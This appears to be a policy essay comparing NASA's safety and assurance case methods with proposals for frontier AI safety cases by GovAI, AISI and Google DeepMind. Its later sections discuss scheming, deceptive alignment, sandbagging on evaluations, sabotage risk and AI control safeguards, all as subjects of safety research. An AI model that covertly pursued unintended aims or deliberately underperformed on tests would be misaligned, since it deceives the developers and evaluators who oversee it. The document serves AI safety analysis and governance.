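NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned two studies of this question. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in various industries and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. The same researchers surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017). They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and set out the supposed mechanism behind each, with the evidence for and against it.

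These studies are a good guide to what practitioners believe and why. They cannot establish whether assurance cases make projects safer, because neither study compared projects with and without them. Safety cases have spread through many industries with little empirical evidence of what they achieve. Researchers do not even clearly understand how engineers write them in practice, which they would need to know to choose the most important claims to test.

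Researchers could still test some of the claimed benefits on a small scale. For instance, they could plant flaws in a design, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to follow a checklist, and count the flaws each team finds. Even if the teams writing safety cases found more, the experiment would not show how well safety cases work under the commercial and political pressures that affected the Nimrod.

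Official guidance favours safety cases more strongly than the evidence supports. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, cites government guidance on secure systems in ranking bare assertion as the weakest form of assurance, accumulated test results as stronger, and a reasoned argument from evidence as the strongest. The ranking is logically reasonable, since a good case includes the test results and also explains what they mean. However, producing a document of the top-ranked type, as the Nimrod safety case nominally was, does not necessarily make an organisation safer.

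### Attempts to measure confidence

DO-178C sets fewer objectives for less critical software. The number falls from 71 at the most critical level to 69, 62 and 26 at the lower levels. The number that developers must meet with independent checking falls proportionally faster, from 33 to 21, 8 and 5. Rushby (2017) observes that if the full list makes a compelling case, the shorter lists must make a weaker one, and that a measure of confidence would help to determine what is lost.

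Researchers have proposed many such measures. Some use Bayesian networks, in which an analyst estimates how probable each claim is, given the claims and evidence beneath it, and a computer calculates the probability of the top claim. Others use Dempster-Shafer theory, in which the analyst can leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing all of it between "true" and "false".

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of these proposals. The proposers had generally given an example in which their method produced a plausible answer, but had not tested it in a controlled experiment. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. This supports NASA's decision to leave the overall judgement to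 experts, although nobody has shown that the experts' figures are accurate either.

### NASA's policy since 2014

After the handbook, NASA extended the method from safety to the success of missions as a whole, so its later documents use the term "assurance case". *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2021) reports that an internal assessment found that project reviews often treated safety and mission success as an afterthought. The paper proposes a new standard, partly because NASA can write compliance with a standard into a contract but cannot impose its internal procedures on outside companies. By June 2021 an initial draft of the standard was nearly complete.

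NASA adopted the principle the following year. Its July 2022 policy directive requires project managers to support their claims of progress with "systematic argumentation, explicit assumptions, and objective evidence". The heads of NASA's mission directorates formally accept the resulting cases. Technical Authorities, who oversee projects independently, state whether they agree that a case is adequate. The directive applies to contractors only as far as their contracts specify. In NASA's *NPD 8700.1 Restructured to Focus on Evolved Agency Needs* (2022), Frank Groen, by then deputy chief of safety, explained that NASA would accept industry's alternatives to its own standards if "the case can be made" that the risk is within the agreed limits.

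*Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach to Safety and Mission Success* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest short account of the method. The acquirer first decides how much risk it will accept to the crew, the mission and anything else the flight could harm. NASA divides robotic missions into four classes by how much risk it can tolerate. Dezfuli and colleagues recommend a numerical limit for the two least tolerant classes and a comparison for the next, such as a chance of failure no higher than that of an earlier mission. The most tolerant class has no limit, but missions in all four classes must pass the ASARP test.

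Before each phase of the project, the provider says what evidence it will produce, and the two sides agree on what would be enough. The acquirer might require a 95% probability that a component is at least 99.9% reliable. At the end of the phase, the provider submits the updated case, and the acquirer decides whether the project may continue. In the 2021 paper, Dezfuli and colleagues offer this as a partial answer to the charge of confirmation bias, because a provider that has fixed its evidence in advance cannot write a case afterwards to justify whatever happened. This is a real improvement, much like scientists registering a study's methods before collecting data, but it does not help if both sides overlook an important danger when they make the plan.

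The new approach depends less on PRA. In 2021 NASA planned to retire the procedure that required PRA for its highest-priority projects, because simulation was replacing some older techniques and the provider was supposed to choose its own methods. Dezfuli and colleagues still ask for margins and backups against unknown and underappreciated risks, but their 2024 paper does not prescribe a safety performance factor.

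In March 2025 NASA published *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, by Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues. They warn that the results of a probabilistic risk assessment cannot by themselves prove that a mission's risk is acceptable. They also expect a case to address safety culture, management, budgets and schedules. Haddon-Cave found problems of these kinds behind the loss of the Nimrod. But the requirements in the guidance are illustrative, and NASA can use them as a template if it decides to write binding ones.

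NASA had still not issued the standard by early December 2026. It does not appear in NASA's *8000* series of safety standards, and NASA's safety office did not list it among the policies under review in November. NASA continues to list both volumes of the *System Safety Handbook* as guidance. Its managers therefore must argue from evidence that their missions are safe enough, but they have no binding standard for writing or judging such a case.

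No NASA flight programme appears to have published a full risk-informed safety case. The 2024 paper names no mission that has used the method, and the handbook's ion thruster example uses hypothetical data. NASA may have cases that it keeps private, since companies often regard design information as proprietary. The clearest official use is a narrower one, in planetary protection. According to the 2025 guidance, NASA's planetary protection rules recommend an assurance case for missions that bring samples back from other worlds. Officials would consult it when deciding whether to start the return journey, whether to land the samples on Earth and whether to release them from containment.

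The method also requires an acquirer with enough expertise to question a company's claims. In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, urged the agency to strengthen its oversight as it moves to commercially provided spacecraft. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military Aerospace, 2026) reports that the panel counted the loss of staff and NASA's approach to buying spacecraft among the main sources of difficulty.

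## How AI safety-case proposals use the aerospace precedent

### GovAI's proposal

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explain how developers of frontier AI could use safety cases. They divide a safety case into four components. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and how long the case remains valid. The objectives define "safe enough". The evidence includes test results and expert judgements, and the arguments explain why this evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. Reviewers should assume that a system is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise.

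Several AI developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for assessing and reducing severe risks. A framework usually lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and sets thresholds above which the company must add safeguards. A safety case, by contrast, covers a single system. A developer could base a safety case on its framework by showing that the system is below every threshold, but it would also have to explain why that makes the system safe to release.

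Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. They define unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer makes an inability argument, claiming the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. Experts choose a set of capability "red lines", and tests show the model does not cross them. The evidence also includes a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release and attempts by outsiders to make it misbehave.

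The sketch has a numerical objective, but no step in the argument turns test results into a probability. Even if a model failed every test of its biological weapons knowledge, a reader would not know whether the annual risk was 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁴. NASA uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for this step. Buhl and colleagues say that the sketch is only an illustration and may not be sound.

### What AI researchers cite NASA for

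Buhl and colleagues cite volume 2 of NASA's handbook once, in a list of industries, to show that safety cases have spread to aerospace. They take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. They more often cite another NASA publication, the 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues, to support their statements that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, that safety cases help people combine evidence and discuss disagreements, and that safety cases need capable reviewers. They cite a 2001 paper on Space Shuttle software as their example of how aerospace companies use safety cases.

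None of this comes from the risk-informed safety case. Buhl and colleagues do mention the principle that developers should reduce some risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This principle resembles NASA's ASARP test, but they present it as common practice in other industries.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on NASA even less. Its August 2024 post, *Safety cases at AISI*, quotes the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and does not mention NASA. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, does not mention NASA either. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint work by AISI and GovAI, provides a template for arguing that a model cannot significantly help cyberattackers. It cites no NASA publication. Its aviation sources are the UK Civil Aviation Authority's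 rules for air traffic services and a 2019 journal article on aviation safety cases. Goemans and colleagues took more from templates for self-driving vehicles, and they warn that the wider literature does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI.

AISI's later sketches include one on AI control, the use of safeguards to stop a model from causing harm even if it tries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), these sketches build on a classification of safety arguments by Clymer and other AI researchers.

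NASA adapted its definition of a safety case from the same UK Ministry of Defence definition that GovAI and AISI use. AI safety cases therefore resemble NASA's mainly because both come from British practice. The AI proposals mostly cite aerospace as an example of an industry that already has safety cases. This is modest support because, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

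### A numerical limit

GovAI gives no derivation for its figure of 10⁻⁷, whereas NASA worked out its limit from Shuttle data. Goemans and colleagues avoid numbers altogether, and their top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They think a numerical threshold would imply "a level of calculability and rigour" that nobody can yet achieve. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to have qualitative objectives and later ones to measure risk more directly.

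A safety argument can be good without being numerical, and NASA sets no numerical limit for some robotic missions. Buhl and colleagues allow comparisons, such as the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. A developer might similarly argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one already in public use. This would work only if the earlier model was safe enough, and a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass. NASA omits the limit for missions whose failure it can best tolerate, whereas the AI proposals concern catastrophes.

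*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a way to supply the missing PRA. Assessors sample the range of possible hazards by looking at different aspects of a system, then trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards to see how each hazard could lead to harm. A workbook guides their estimates, and they record their reasoning and uncertainty. This could uncover scenarios that a developer had missed and make estimates easier to challenge. However, the method does not provide failure rates, so many of the probabilities would have to come from judgement. That is a concern because the early Shuttle estimate that relied on engineering judgement was far too optimistic.

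### A margin for unknown risks

Neither GovAI nor NASA has applied the safety performance factor to AI, but the arithmetic is simple. With GovAI's limit and a factor of 5, the known risk would have to stay below

10⁻⁷ / 5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year,

or one such event in 50 million years. The other 8 × 10⁻⁸ would be the allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks.

The factor of 5 has no basis for frontier AI. NASA drew its factors mainly from the failure records of earlier vehicles. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and one long enough to test a limit as low as GovAI's would be almost impossible to collect. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁷ a year, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

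NASA's table gives little basis for choosing a margin for AI. The row that best describes an AI company, for a new technology that engineers poorly understand and build under extreme time pressure, has a factor of 10. But that row has little evidence behind it even for rockets, and AI has no thorough PRA to apply the factor to. NASA also distrusts such margins for risks that come from physics rather than management. Unexpected behaviour in a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands seems closer to a physical risk.

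For such risks NASA recommends physical margins and backups, advice that applies better to AI. The GovAI sketch leaves room for a year of improvements from better prompts and tools, and for some additional training. The developer must write a new safety case once these allowances run out. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting capability thresholds conservatively, so that a model can be somewhat stronger than the tests indicated without being dangerous. These margins protect against underestimating a tested capability but do little about kinds of harm that nobody foresaw. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

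Developers could still record how often users get a released model to do something that evaluators had concluded it could not do, and how far the model's capability exceeded the evaluators' estimate. This would give them a margin based on experience, although it would be a margin for capability rather than for deaths.

### An independent acquirer

NASA can refuse a spacecraft if the company's safety case does not convince it, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model. Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team should write the safety case, another should review it and senior managers should decide. AISI's February 2025 post describes a similar sequence, in which a red team (people who try to find faults) and then a decision-maker can each send the case back. If all of these people work for the developer, they share an interest in releasing the model.

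Buhl and colleagues want third parties to help review safety cases, and cite the Nimrod inquiry as part of their evidence that these cases fail without capable reviewers. But they say independent reviewers tend to have less time and less experience with frontier models than a company's own safety team.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and it cited tests as evidence that Gemini did not have both. Six independent reviewers each spent about a day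 a week on the review for three months.

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment. The case did not define "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It included no estimate of the remaining risk or level of confidence in its conclusion. The reviewers considered the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini lacked strong stealth abilities on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

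They also challenged the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which Google DeepMind had inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, so they show how much damage one bad change can do, but not how easily a saboteur could get one approved.

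This came much closer to what NASA asks of its evaluators than the work of the Nimrod's independent adviser did. But the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and no authority over it. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analyses. An acquirer can do this because it controls the decision, but no outside body had that role for Gemini.

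### Updating with experience

NASA tightens a vehicle's limit as experience grows. Buhl and colleagues similarly want developers to start a safety case early and keep revising it. After release, a developer would track, for example, how often the model refuses harmful requests, and revise the case if someone found a new way around the safeguards.

Goemans and colleagues ask for monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm might come faster than the developer could respond and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw the model.

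AI developers also benefit less from experience than NASA does. NASA drops the margin for unknown risks only after a long series of flights, but AI companies replace their models often, and each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Even the same model can become more capable after release if users give it better tools, so its safety case may need new evidence to remain valid. The reviewers of the Gemini case add that its argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, such as situational awareness, and that developers are trying to improve some of them.

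### Confidence in AI safety cases

NASA relies on a panel of experts to judge the overall level of confidence in a safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to calculate it for an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to produce a number but thought the attempt could improve the safety case. They also suggested a way to decide which possible flaws to investigate first.

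To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used a Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise their answers. All the panellists were language models, so the exercise is easy to repeat and the reasoning is easy to inspect. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and similar models may overlook the same problems. In NASA's thruster example, the most useful contribution came from the one expert who disagreed with the others.

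The reviewers of the Gemini case had a similar experience when they considered how much more likely the test results would be if the developer's claims were true than if they were false. They decided the probabilities were too subjective to publish. The two reviewers who did this found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful. Their experience is consistent with NASA's refusal to recommend a general formula for combining confidence in separate claims.

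### The charge of neglecting established practice

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but neglected much of the practice. In established industries, engineers identify hazards at the start, design them out where they can, reduce the rest and keep records until the system is retired. By contrast, AI proposals focus on whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash when tested.

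Feakins and colleagues also raise some good detailed objections. In the cyber template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack is supported only by evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument beneath it. They treat this as a mistake in the notation, but the reasoning is also flawed, because good monitoring shows only that a developer might notice a new kind of attack, which doesn't mean there is no risk of one.

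This criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who, as the critics concede, discuss the whole life of a system. It applies better to the 2025 AISI paper *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues. According to Feakins and colleagues, that paper implies that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod aircraft's history suggests the opposite, because poor management undermined its safety case and more is at stake with more powerful systems.

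The critics offer a worked safety case of their own, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the developer presents evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

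The example of a model that learns about weapons from its training data illustrates how a developer can reduce risk. The data are too vast for the developer to remove every trace of this information, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

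This gives a reader more to check than a set of final test scores. But the example includes no estimate of how much risk each measure removes, and no explanation of why the remaining risk is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction could make the calculated risk infinite, and they turn to the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That does not solve the problem, because no precaution's cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. NASA also sets a minimum level of safety, so it does not rely on the principle alone.

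AISI can reply that it presented its early work as unfinished. In August 2024 it said that nobody could yet build full safety cases for much more advanced models, and that it wanted sketches to reveal open problems and guide research. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), AISI researcher Jacob Pfau describes how his team does this by dividing a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel. This is a good defence of using sketches to plan research, but it does not justify a developer releasing a model on the basis of one.

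### Use by developers and in law

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a safety case covering every serious risk from a frontier AI system. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini covered only scheming. Anthropic published sketches of parts of a safety case in 2024. It later issued reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and the evaluation organisation METR reviewed those reports. Some researchers prefer risk reports like these to safety cases. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who shares Leveson's concern about confirmation bias and fears that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe.

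No law appears to require a safety case for frontier AI. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues noted that the field lacked the established regulations and standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to manage the risks of their most capable models, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to check compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but these need not contain an argument that any particular model is safe.

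### Inability arguments and rising capabilities

The cyber template starts with the easiest ways to cause harm. If a model cannot help a technically minded amateur attack critical infrastructure, it probably cannot help with anything harder. This avoids a lot of testing while models are weak. Once a model can give that help, the developer must instead show that safeguards will prevent misuse.

Confidence should fall even before a model reaches that point. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* (2024) explains that as test results approach a danger threshold, it matters more whether the threshold is set correctly and whether the tests measured the model's full ability. Frontier models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a developer could hardly use the cyber template for the strongest ones.

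A more capable model might also sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test). Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for 2024 models. They suggest training a model on successful examples to bring out hidden abilities, but admit that this could fail. NASA's thruster tests had many gaps, but the evaluators did not have to account for sandbagging.

Buhl and colleagues expect developers to move from arguing that a model is unable to cause harm to arguing that controls prevent harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Developers will need these arguments for more dangerous systems, but when Buhl and colleagues wrote, the methods for supporting them were much less developed than those for showing inability. Inability will still matter in part, because, as AISI points out, a developer relying on safeguards against misuse must also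 argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.
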